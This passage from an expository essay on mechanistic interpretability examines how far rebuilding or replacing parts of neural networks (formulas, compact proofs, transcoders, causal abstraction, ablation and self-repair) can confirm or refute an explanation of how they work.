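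That 95% is much better evidence than the low loss. Because 113 is prime, the formula gives the right answer the highest score with any of these frequencies and any positive coefficients, even random ones. It would therefore add correctly even if the network worked in a completely different way. The formula's loss is lower than the network's because the formula leaves out whatever the network does that doesn't help with addition.

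The formula for the logits also describes only the network's output, so the replaced neurons are a better test of what happens inside. Nanda and colleagues approximated each of the 433 neurons with a polynomial in the sines and cosines of the two inputs at a single frequency. The form of each polynomial came from the account, but its coefficients were fitted to the neuron it replaced. The fitted numbers could still have contradicted the account, but didn't. The first identity requires the two products to have equal weights with opposite signs, and for one frequency the network's weights were 44.6 and −43.6.

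Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the cosines and sines of the sum raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (about 4.73). Together, the replacements are strong evidence that the explanation is right for this network, although *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that transformers can learn a different algorithm for the same task.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

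An explanation can do well on average even if it fails badly on a few inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues set a stricter standard by using explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. An explanation does well if the proof takes little computation to check and the bound is close to the true accuracy.

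The networks were small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers and four in each list, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is long and doesn't require understanding how the network works.

A shorter proof could start from the explanation that an attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The 64 possible numbers form only 2,016 pairs of different numbers, so someone can check how much more the head attends to the larger number in each pair and how well it copies each number. If both effects are strong enough, the network must give the right answer for a huge number of lists that nobody has run.

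A proof is difficult because it has to allow for the worst case. Suppose that, for one input list, the explained part of the network puts the right answer ahead by 3, and the unexplained part could raise or lower this lead by up to 2. The right answer still wins by at least 1, so the proof covers this list. If the unexplained part could change the lead by up to 4, the proof fails for this list, even if the actual change is nearly always tiny. Mean ablation is much more lenient because it sets everything outside the circuit to its average value.

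The method also penalizes borrowing from the original network. A proof can use any detail of the network's weights, but each detail makes the proof longer. An explanation that amounts to copying the network will therefore give a tight bound but a very long proof.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small leftover errors in the weights with no describable pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these allowances compound through the calculation.

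Later work has extended the method to slightly harder cases. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) found a compact explanation of the MLP in a modular-addition network, where each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learned to combine reorderings of five objects. They used their explanation to build proofs that took about a third of the computing time of checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee. It is a good sign for the method that some plausible explanations fail it. But all these networks are tiny, and compounding errors are likely to be much worse in a large one.

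### Replacement models

Nobody understands a large language model well enough to write its weights by hand or prove much about it. A more practical approach is to train substitute parts that are easier to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder.

The transcoder replaces the MLPs, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It has many more units, called *features*, and only a few are active at any time, which makes it easier to say what each one responds to. A feature reads the running sum at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the original MLPs while using as few features as possible. A network with its MLPs swapped for a transcoder is called a *replacement model*.

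Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next token on about half of a varied set of prompts. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59% for its best transcoder and describes this as consistent with the earlier results.

Agreement on half of all next tokens is impressive for a system made of interpretable features, since there are many thousands of tokens to choose from. But the replacement model still often fails to reproduce the network's behaviour. If each token had an independent 50% chance of matching, the chance of matching ten in a row would be about 0.1%. Much of the agreement also comes from keeping the original attention heads and training the transcoder directly to reproduce the outputs it replaces. People interpret the features only after training, so the replacement model would work equally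 well if every interpretation were wrong.

The mismatches arise partly because errors build up from layer to layer. The substitute for the first MLP is slightly wrong, so the next layer receives an input slightly different from any it would get in the original network. That layer adds its own error and may enlarge the inherited one. Suppose each layer adds an error of 2% and all the errors point the same way. If layers leave the inherited error unchanged, the total after 18 layers is 36%. If each layer shrinks it by 10%, the total is 17%, and if each layer enlarges it by 10%, the total is 91%. Substitutes that look excellent when tested one layer at a time can therefore combine into a poor copy of the whole network.

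To study individual prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use a *local* replacement model, which corrects all these errors. They run the original network on the prompt and record the output of every MLP. Wherever the transcoder's output differs, they add an *error term* equal to the difference. They also freeze the numbers that the network uses to rescale its running sum, and the attention patterns, so each head gives each token the same weight as in the original run.

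The local version then produces exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error term is defined to make up any difference. If an MLP's true output is 5.0 and the features supply 4.2, an error term of 0.8 brings the total to 5.0. If the features supplied nothing, the error term would be 5.0 and the total would be the same. Even a transcoder full of random numbers would match perfectly, so the match doesn't count as passing a test. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

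The local version is still useful. With the attention patterns frozen, researchers can calculate the effect of one feature on another by multiplying and adding, and can then draw a graph of how the active features lead to the output. The graph includes error terms, which show how much of the result the features don't explain. But the graph leaves out why the heads attended where they did, which is sometimes the most important part of the mechanism. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, most of the computation serves to make the name movers attend to the right name. Anthropic researchers have since developed a way to trace attention scores back to pairs of features, which partly fills this gap.

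A graph can be tested when it predicts something that its builders didn't put in. Ameisen and colleagues suppress or strengthen features in the original network, then check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The recorded error terms can't guarantee that these predictions hold, because the terms are correct only for the run without these changes.

The same caution applies to circuits in other kinds of replacement model. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a feature for upper-half curves back through a simpler curve detector to line detectors, much as Cammarata and colleagues did in InceptionV1. It is encouraging that a very different kind of network also seems to build curves from lines. But the circuit is in the replacement model, so it explains the vision transformer only if the two work in the same way.

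Gao and colleagues have tried a different substitute, again with preliminary results. They train one of their weight-sparse transformers alongside an ordinary model and connect the two at every layer with *bridges*, which translate each model's activations into the other's. The sparse model can then stand in for the ordinary one. But the bridges are also trained, so they could learn to do more than translate and hide part of the mechanism.

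### Agreement after matching interventions

A formula or a simple program can produce the same outputs as a network by different steps. *Causal abstraction* is a way to compare the steps. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a version for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). It requires the program and the network to agree after the same change is made inside both.

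The researcher first matches each intermediate value in the program with a place in the network, such as a group of neurons, that is supposed to hold the same value. Each test then uses two inputs, called the *base* and the *source*:

1. Run the program on the source and note the intermediate value.
2. Run the program on the base, but replace its intermediate value with the one from the source. Note the answer.
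3. Run the network on the source and record the activations at the matching place.
4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the activations there with the recorded ones. Compare its answer with the program's.

The program is a causal abstraction of the network if the two answers agree for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value in the account, including when several values are changed at once. In practice, researchers usually report how often the answers agree.

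Suppose a program adds three numbers by computing *a* + *b* and then adding *c*. Someone claims that a network does the same and that a certain group of neurons holds *a* + *b*. To test the claim, we run the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3, but set those neurons to the values they take on a source input of 4, 5, 9. The same swap in the program replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the 3 from the base gives 12. If the claim is right, the network should also answer 12. But if the neurons actually hold *b* + *c* and the network adds *a* afterwards, their value from the source is 5 + 9 = 14, and adding the 1 from the base gives 15. The claim then fails, even though the program and the network give the same answer to every sum when no values are swapped.

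This is why the test requires more than equal outputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 ordinary sums, and both ways of adding get all of them right. There are a million pairs of base and source, and the swaps produce combinations that never occur when the network runs normally. To predict the answers after a swap, an account has to be right about what the neurons hold and how the rest of the network uses it.

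Causal scrubbing also swaps activations between inputs, but it makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour if the account is correct. Causal abstraction includes swaps that should change the answer, and the program has to predict the new answer. These swaps can reveal that a component does nothing, because swapping its activations would leave the answer at 6 even when the program predicts 12.

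Anyone who can add could write the program without using the trained weights, but matching the program's values to places in the network does use information from those weights. Researchers often choose the match by searching or training for the one that gives the best agreement. The more freedom they allow the search, the less evidence a good score provides about the program.

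## When the rebuilt system works but the explanation is wrong or empty

If a rebuild fails and nothing else caused the failure, the explanation is defective. A working rebuild is much weaker evidence that the explanation is correct. The builder may have copied the system without understanding it, or found a different mechanism that gives the same results. Something outside the proposed mechanism may also have helped produce the results.

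### An exact copy

Anyone who has a neural network's weights file can rebuild the network perfectly. The copy gives the same output as the original on every input, even after the same components are removed from both. It therefore scores 100% for faithfulness and passes every test of completeness, yet the person who copied the file may have no idea how the network works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers are in this position with every network they study. They know each weight exactly and can compute the output for any input, but they usually can't say why the network handles new inputs as it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. A good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers, and someone who has it can reproduce them or predict new ones. The five-term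 formula for modular addition does this well, with only ten fitted numbers, while an exact copy compresses nothing. Compression isn't enough, though, because a zip file of the weights is shorter than the weights and no easier to understand.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a way to score explanations that takes both faithfulness and length into account. They start from a standard idea in statistics:

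total description length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,000 possible inputs. Listing all the answers takes 1,000 bits. A simple rule takes 150 bits to write down but gets 20 answers wrong. Correcting each wrong answer means identifying its input, which takes about 10 bits, so the corrections add 200 bits, for a total of 350. A more detailed rule takes 300 bits and gets only two answers wrong, for a total of 320. With corrections included, both rules are shorter than the list, and the detailed rule is the shortest.

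Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum level of faithfulness and then look for the least complex explanation that reaches it, rather than simply choosing the lowest total. If the minimum is 95%, their method selects the simple rule, because it is right 98% of the time and takes half as many bits. If the minimum is 99%, only the detailed rule and the list qualify, and the method selects the detailed rule because it is shorter. The result therefore depends on how much accuracy someone needs, which nobody can determine by examining the network.

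Gauderis and colleagues also apply the minimum to each component. They require the description of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen margin of error. This rules out describing every part of a network as "a mathematical function", which is true and very short but explains nothing. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues similarly penalise copying, since a proof that relies on every weight is very long.

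Complexity is hard to measure. Gauderis and colleagues divide it into the complexity of describing the parts and their wiring, which a computer can calculate, and the complexity of relating those parts to ideas that people already have. The second kind differs from person to person, and they offer no general way to measure it. They do prove that a shorter description of the network gives a better explanation if it reduces the first kind of complexity at least as much as it increases the second. But this is of limited practical use until someone can estimate that increase.

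### Simple, accurate and wrong

Liebig's theory of animal nutrition would probably have scored well for both simplicity and accuracy. It needed only one kind of operation, breaking substances down, and it fitted his data on food and waste. But he could learn little from such data about what happens in between. The carbon going in equals the carbon coming out whether or not the animal makes sugar from other substances and later breaks it down. Bernard found the mistake by looking inside the animal. He fed dogs meat, which contains almost no sugar, and found sugar in the blood leaving their livers.

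Philosophers distinguish *how-possibly* explanations, which describe how a system could produce a phenomenon, from *how-actually* explanations, which describe how it does. A working rebuild establishes a how-possibly explanation. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped Liebig reach a how-actually explanation, because his theory and Bernard's predicted the same totals.

Explanations of neural networks that do modular addition have a similar problem. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues showed that other small networks do the same sums by a different method, which uses the midpoint between two points on a circle.

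On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 is close to the rim, towards half past seven, and the midpoint between 4 and 11 is much nearer the centre, towards half past one. Both pairs add up to three o'clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the same straight line through the centre. A network can therefore find the sum of two numbers by identifying the line their midpoint is on. The signal is weak when the numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The network compensates by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

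A network can add two numbers almost perfectly either by adding angles or by using midpoints, so a rebuild based on one method would reproduce the answers of a network that used the other. Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart because the methods produce different logits. The logit for the right answer depends only on the sum when a network adds angles, but also on how far apart the two numbers are when it uses midpoints.

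Networks with the same wiring and training task can also differ inside. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied 50 trained versions of a model of the fruit fly's visual system, all wired according to the fly's connectome and trained to estimate motion. Dhawan silenced the two families of cells that flies use to detect the direction of motion, then checked whether each model still gave about the same direction and strength of motion for eight test clips. Forty of the models did so for at most two clips, but two models did so for six. A result from one trained network may therefore not hold for another. The test doesn't show exactly what the silenced cells contributed, because they also supply part of the input to the model's final stage.

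### Checking the original system

A how-actually explanation must describe parts that the original system uses. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for this called *mutual manipulability*. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part.

Suppose a cistern has a spare float and valve, set slightly higher than the main pair so that they act only if the main pair fails. A tank rebuilt with just the spare pair would fill to slightly above the usual line and stop. But when someone flushes the original, the main valve closes before the water reaches the spare float. The spare pair works in the rebuild but fails Craver's test, because running the original system has no effect on it.

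The test also excludes parts that change along with the phenomenon without contributing to it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's example of blood flow in the brain, which increases while a person does a mental task. Craver argued that blood flow isn't part of the mechanism because preventing the increase wouldn't stop the person doing the task.

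The usual objection concerns the half of the test that changes the phenomenon. Craver wanted an intervention that affects the parts only by way of the whole. Baumgartner and Casini argue that no such intervention is possible, because the behaviour of the whole can't change unless some of its parts change too. When someone flushes a cistern, for example, the float's movement is part of the refilling rather than an effect of it.

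As Baumgartner and Casini report, Craver and colleagues (2021) responded to such criticism by redefining the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output. Experimenters can intervene on an input without any of these difficulties. To show that a cistern's float belongs to the mechanism, they would do three experiments:

1. Flush the tank and hold the float down. The water should fail to stop at the line.
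2. Lift the float by hand. The water should stop.
3. Flush the tank and leave it alone. The float should rise.

The float's movements in the first two experiments also have to be similar to those in the third. This requirement is useful for neural networks, where an ablation can push a component far outside its normal range. Any effect may then be weak evidence of what the component usually does.

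Baumgartner and Casini accept that the new version avoids impossible interventions, but they find other faults in it. Under this version, a part that passes the test belongs to the mechanism, but a part that fails may or may not belong. For example, either kidney can regulate the blood's concentration on its own, so removing one has no effect, even though both normally contribute. Baumgartner and Casini also describe a part that responds to the input only under some background conditions and affects the output only under others. This part could pass if the experiments were done under different conditions, even though it never carries any influence from input to output.

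This second fault is less serious for neural networks, because researchers can run all three experiments on sentences that differ by a single word. The first fault matters more, because networks often contain backup components. The three experiments are therefore good evidence for including a component in an account but poor evidence for leaving one out.

### Which parts?

Neither version of Craver's test specifies how to divide a system into parts. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) that mechanists say an explanation should describe a mechanism's parts, but don't say what makes one division into parts the right one.

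The cistern could be divided so that one piece is half the float and the nearest half of the arm. Holding this piece down keeps the water running, lifting it stops the water, and it rises when the tank fills, so it passes all three experiments. A builder who copied it along with the remaining pieces would get a working tank. A successful rebuild therefore doesn't rule out this division, even though nobody would choose it.

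Dhawan's results show how much the choice of parts can matter. He searched ten of the fly models for a small set of cell types that would preserve the direction preferences of at least six of the eight kinds of motion-detecting cell. The search succeeded in six models, after adding four to nine cell types to a fixed core. He then treated the connections between cell types as the parts instead. The added cell types had brought in 71 to 164 connections, and he could remove 74–91% of these, leaving 13 to 31, without failing the test.

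The same model therefore has one working circuit made of whole cell types and another made of a small selection of their connections. Dhawan notes that some difference is inevitable because each cell type has many connections. Both circuits are fairly weak successes. When Dhawan also required the cells in the cell-type circuits to respond about as strongly as in the full model, only two of the six circuits passed.

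Gauderis and colleagues' proposal suggests answering Franklin-Hall by preferring the division that allows the shortest faithful description. That would rule out the half-float, because describing its shape and joins takes longer than describing a float and an arm. This seems right for the cistern, but it is harder to apply to neural networks, because the best division may use parts that nobody has named yet.

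### Many explanations of one network

Even when the parts are settled, a network may have several explanations that pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to try every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

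They first ran each possible circuit with everything else deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND (both inputs are 1) or OR (at least one is). They found 45,543 consistent interpretations across the 85 circuits, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, about 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2.1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do. Both descriptions fit it perfectly, and with several neurons the possible combinations of descriptions multiply.

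Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, using causal abstraction, which requires an algorithm and a network to agree after corresponding changes are made inside both. They tested two ways of computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, and the other checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". Both algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map their steps onto its neurons.

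Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle.

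These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because adding one useless connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit. The networks also have only four basic inputs, apart from added noise, and a richer task would give researchers more chances to tell the interpretations apart. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network on a less artificial task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. They also report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

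Causal abstraction becomes weaker still if researchers can match an algorithm to a network however they like. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that any algorithm can match any network without some restriction, such as requiring linear representations. Sutter and colleagues got perfect agreement between an algorithm for the indirect-object task and language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

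The matching function is responsible for this. If a network's activations are different for every input, as they can be even in a random network, a sufficiently flexible function can recover the input from them. It can then calculate whatever the algorithm requires at that step and translate the result back into activations that lead to the right output. Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only simple functions, such as linear ones. This is sensible, but it assumes that the network stores information in a simple form, which the test can't confirm.

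### A circuit with no way through

The values substituted for a switched-off component can also produce the response expected of the circuit. Dhawan's fly model has 604 kinds of connection between cell types. He searched for small sets of them that could reproduce the full model's response to at least six of the eight clips. In one version, he fixed the current in every connection outside the set at its average for that clip.

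The search succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, finding sets with a median of only 4.5 connections. But in 13 of those 16 sets, no path led from the light-detecting cells to the stage that reports motion, so these circuits couldn't have been passing on any information about the clip.

The information came from the averages. Suppose a connection has an average current of 0.8 when stripes move to the right and 0.3 when they move to the left. Fixing the current at 0.8 during a clip of rightward motion reveals the direction. Wang and colleagues avoided this in the indirect-object test by averaging over sentences with unrelated names. When Dhawan set the other currents to zero instead, no search succeeded in any of the ten models, even with 60 connections. Setting them to zero may be too severe, but the difference is large enough to discredit the tiny circuits.

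A lenient score can produce empty successes too. Dhawan also tried counting a circuit as successful if its output was more than 80% of the full model's, with no upper limit. Circuits with two to eight connections passed, but they matched the full model on at most two of the eight clips.

For his main measurements of single connections, Dhawan used averages from clips showing motion in other directions. Checking whether a circuit has a path from input to output is even easier, and would have exposed most of these sets without running the model.

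### Backups left outside the circuit

Some circuits work by themselves but are only part of what the network uses. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, looked for this problem in *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. Their version of the method finds the pieces that a network needs for a chosen set of inputs and puts everything else into a remainder.

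The method favours using as few pieces as possible. If a network has two mechanisms for the same job, the search may keep one and leave the other in the remainder, and a faithfulness test won't reveal the omission.

To look for hidden backups, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each piece twice, once from the bare circuit and once from the full network. If the rest of the network contains a backup, the removal should damage the circuit but barely affect the full network. They first tried this on a small network they had built to have backups. It copied a number using two attention layers, and during training they often switched off one layer at random, so each learned to copy the number alone. The test exposed many redundant pieces that the decomposition had missed.

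They then applied the test to two language models. In the first, they had found 1,638 pieces that process CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. The circuit made from these pieces predicted CSS somewhat like the full model and did much worse on other languages. Some pieces seemed to have backups in the remainder, although Vigouroux and Sharkey call this evidence preliminary.

The second circuit completes two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". It had no obvious hidden backups, but this is only mildly reassuring because the test detects a backup only when it compensates almost completely for the missing piece. Removing a piece also often damaged the full network more than the circuit, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

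Leaving a backup mechanism out of an explanation matters more for some purposes than for others. One of the two mechanisms may be enough to explain how a model *can* complete a line of code, but deleting a piece of knowledge from the model requires finding both.

### One explanation or several?

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that having several explanations isn't a problem. If each one predicts what the network will do and helps people control it, there may be no need to choose between them. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

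Some of the rival explanations of the XOR networks may be compatible in this way. The neuron that can be described as either an OR gate or an AND gate carries both kinds of information, so neither description of its activation is false. The open question is which information the later neurons use. In other cases, accepting both explanations would be a mistake. A network that adds angles and one that uses midpoints differ in which sums they answer with high confidence. A description of a circuit that leaves out its backup may be good enough for some purposes, but it wrongly predicts what will happen when someone removes part of the circuit.

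Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a stricter standard. They distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which also requires the intermediate steps to match. The activations the explanation predicts at each layer should be close to the real ones over a specified range of inputs. This standard would rule out using the midpoint method to explain a network that adds angles, even if both always gave the right answer.

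The standard rests on their view that a trained network has one ideal explanation for researchers to find, and the results of Méloux and colleagues give reason to question that view. An exact copy of the network would meet the standard, because its activations are identical to the original's, so an explanation must also be simpler than the network. Researchers also need a way to translate between a step such as "add the two angles" and a list of activations before they can compare them. If they can choose any translation, they face the problem that Sutter and colleagues found. Gauderis and colleagues add that a network's layers may not correspond to meaningful steps, so matching an explanation layer by layer could be the wrong comparison.

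Even so, requiring the internal steps to match seems better than accepting every explanation that reproduces the output, provided researchers fix the translation in advance and test it on changes they didn't use to find it. Vigouroux and Sharkey did something like this with the Python circuit. They chose two pairs of pieces that seemed to store the endings "np" and "pd", and swapped the patterns that the pieces in each pair write, though they hadn't trained the decomposition to survive such a swap. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most of their other predictions hardly changed. Two pairs are a small sample, and the phrases are short and memorised. But the edit depended on knowing what particular pieces do, and someone with only an exact copy of the weights wouldn't have known which numbers to change.

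## When the rebuild fails but the explanation may be right

Lüdersdorff's yeast produced no gas after an hour of grinding, probably because the grinding had ruined the enzymes. The result therefore didn't show that only living cells can ferment sugar. A failed rebuild counts against an explanation only if the rebuild included the parts, operations and background conditions that the explanation describes, and even a careful builder can be wrong about whether it did.

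### What a failed test refutes

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the general problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Physicists can't derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, because they also need assumptions about their instruments and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. Rebuilding has the same structure:

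correct account + working parts + right background conditions + sound measurement → phenomenon

If the phenomenon doesn't appear, the account, the rebuild, or both are at fault. The failure is stronger evidence against the account when the rebuild is more likely to be sound. Suppose a biologist is 70% confident in an account, and the phenomenon appears if and only if the account and the rebuild are both sound. If the rebuild has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance of a failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. The chance that the account is correct and the phenomenon still doesn't appear is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. After a failure, the biologist's confidence should drop to 0.07 ÷ 0.37, or 19%. If the rebuild has only a 50% chance of being sound, confidence should drop only to 54%.

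Neural networks can have this problem too, even though researchers can copy every weight exactly. What a component does also depends on its inputs, and switching off the rest of the network changes them.

### Ablation can damage what it leaves running

When researchers overwrite most of what a network's components add to the running sum, the remaining components may receive sums that no text would produce. They were not trained on such sums, so a circuit with all the right heads could still give the wrong answer.

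Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing a component's output. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later components need. *Spoofing* adds false information, as when an output taken from "The key to the cabinet" makes later layers treat a plural subject as singular. Later layers may also receive both singular and plural signals for the same subject, a combination that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows that the component's information mattered.

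Their method, *optimal ablation*, fixes the component's output at whichever constant does the least harm:

*a*\* = the constant *a* that minimises the average of L(Mₐ(*x*), M(*x*)) over the inputs *x*

M(*x*) is the full network's prediction, Mₐ(*x*) is its prediction with the component fixed at *a*, and the loss L measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson find the constant *a* by starting from the component's average output and adjusting it in many small steps, much as in training.

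Suppose the loss is 0.9 when a component is fixed at zero, 0.5 when it is fixed at its average, and 0.3 when it is fixed at the best constant, the one that gives the lowest loss. None of these values depends on the input, so all three remove the same information. Missing information can therefore account for at most 0.3 of the loss in each case, and the rest must come from spoofing. Using the component's values from random other inputs can't give a lower average loss than the best constant, because that average is taken over the losses of many constants.

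Li and Janson tried this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11% of the loss with zeros, 33% of that with averages, and 18% of that with values from random inputs. By this measure, most of the damage found with the usual methods comes from spoofing.

The circuits found by hand also look better under optimal ablation. With the other kinds of ablation, an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found indirect-object circuit and 84–85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. In a second task, where GPT-2 small has to complete phrases such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, the improvement over the hand-found circuit was 42%, compared with 70–84% for the other kinds of ablation. Li and Janson suggest that spoofing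 had made the hand-found circuits look worse than they were. This is plausible, but it relies partly on assuming that those circuits were good.

A constant fitted to the task can also help a circuit. It can't encode which name is repeated in a particular sentence, but it might raise the logits of names in general, which would make the circuit look better than it is. Optimal ablation is therefore more informative when a circuit fails than when it succeeds. If the search found the best constants and the circuit still fails, the choice of constants isn't the reason.

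*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) disables heads differently, by making each one attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. The head can no longer weight some of these tokens more than others, but its output still depends on the text. This is only a partial ablation by Li and Janson's definition, so a circuit that works under it may still be getting information from the disabled heads.

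### Components that compensate

The remaining components may also behave differently once others are removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed sentences about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured a layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and then how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the contribution. It should have been at least as large, because ablation removes the contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

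Later layers were making up for part of what the ablation removed. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some MLPs that normally reduce the preferred answer's logit also reduced it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches parts off at random during training, so training had not prepared it for missing parts.

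Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They defined it like this:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

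Part of this is only arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running sum by a number that reflects its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by less and the other contributions count for more. If the divisor is S before the ablation and S′ after it, and no other component changes:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

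If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, but they treat this number as a rough guide.

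Another cause is cancellation. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect on any one token, but which neurons they are can vary between tokens. In one test, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens. Attention heads can have a similar effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two of the negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair when the name movers in the indirect-object circuit were ablated. The backup heads compensated by a different mechanism.

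Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but the rescaling result made them more cautious. Much of the effect may be a by-product of putting the network into states it never normally reaches. They also consider whether many heads can do the same job, with a later one doing it if no earlier one has. Backup name movers support this idea, since they start copying names when they receive the running sum that the name movers normally read. But induction heads don't seem to have such replacements.

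Self-repair can make a rebuild fail by hiding a part that the rebuild needs. Suppose a researcher keeps only the heads whose removal lowers the logit by at least 0.3. The head that contributes 0.5 is left out, because removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rebuild then lacks both that head and the components that compensated for it, so it loses the full 0.5. The explanation is missing a part, though it may be right about all the others. Rushing and Nanda think this is a smaller problem for the most important heads, because partial compensation is unlikely to hide them, but borderline heads could be left out.

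Rescaling can distort the rebuild. When most of the network is switched off, the running sum may be much smaller than usual, so dividing by its size exaggerates whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda suggest not setting the switched-off parts to zero, or holding the divisor at its normal value. If a failed circuit works once the divisor is normal, the original failure was not evidence against it.

### Networks whose parts have no separate jobs

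A rebuild can also fail because the parts have no separate functions to identify, which is a more basic problem than damage or compensation. Bechtel and Richardson discuss such systems in chapter 9 of *Discovering Complexity*, "'Emergent' Phenomena in Interconnected Networks".

A network of three lamps, A, B and C, shows what can go wrong. Each second, A copies B's previous state, B copies C's, and C takes the opposite of A's. If all three are off at first, C comes on first, then B, then A, and they go off in the same order. The pattern repeats every six seconds. No single lamp produces this rhythm, which comes from the way the lamps are connected. But holding any one of them off stops it, so an experimenter who removes parts could mistake each lamp for the clock.

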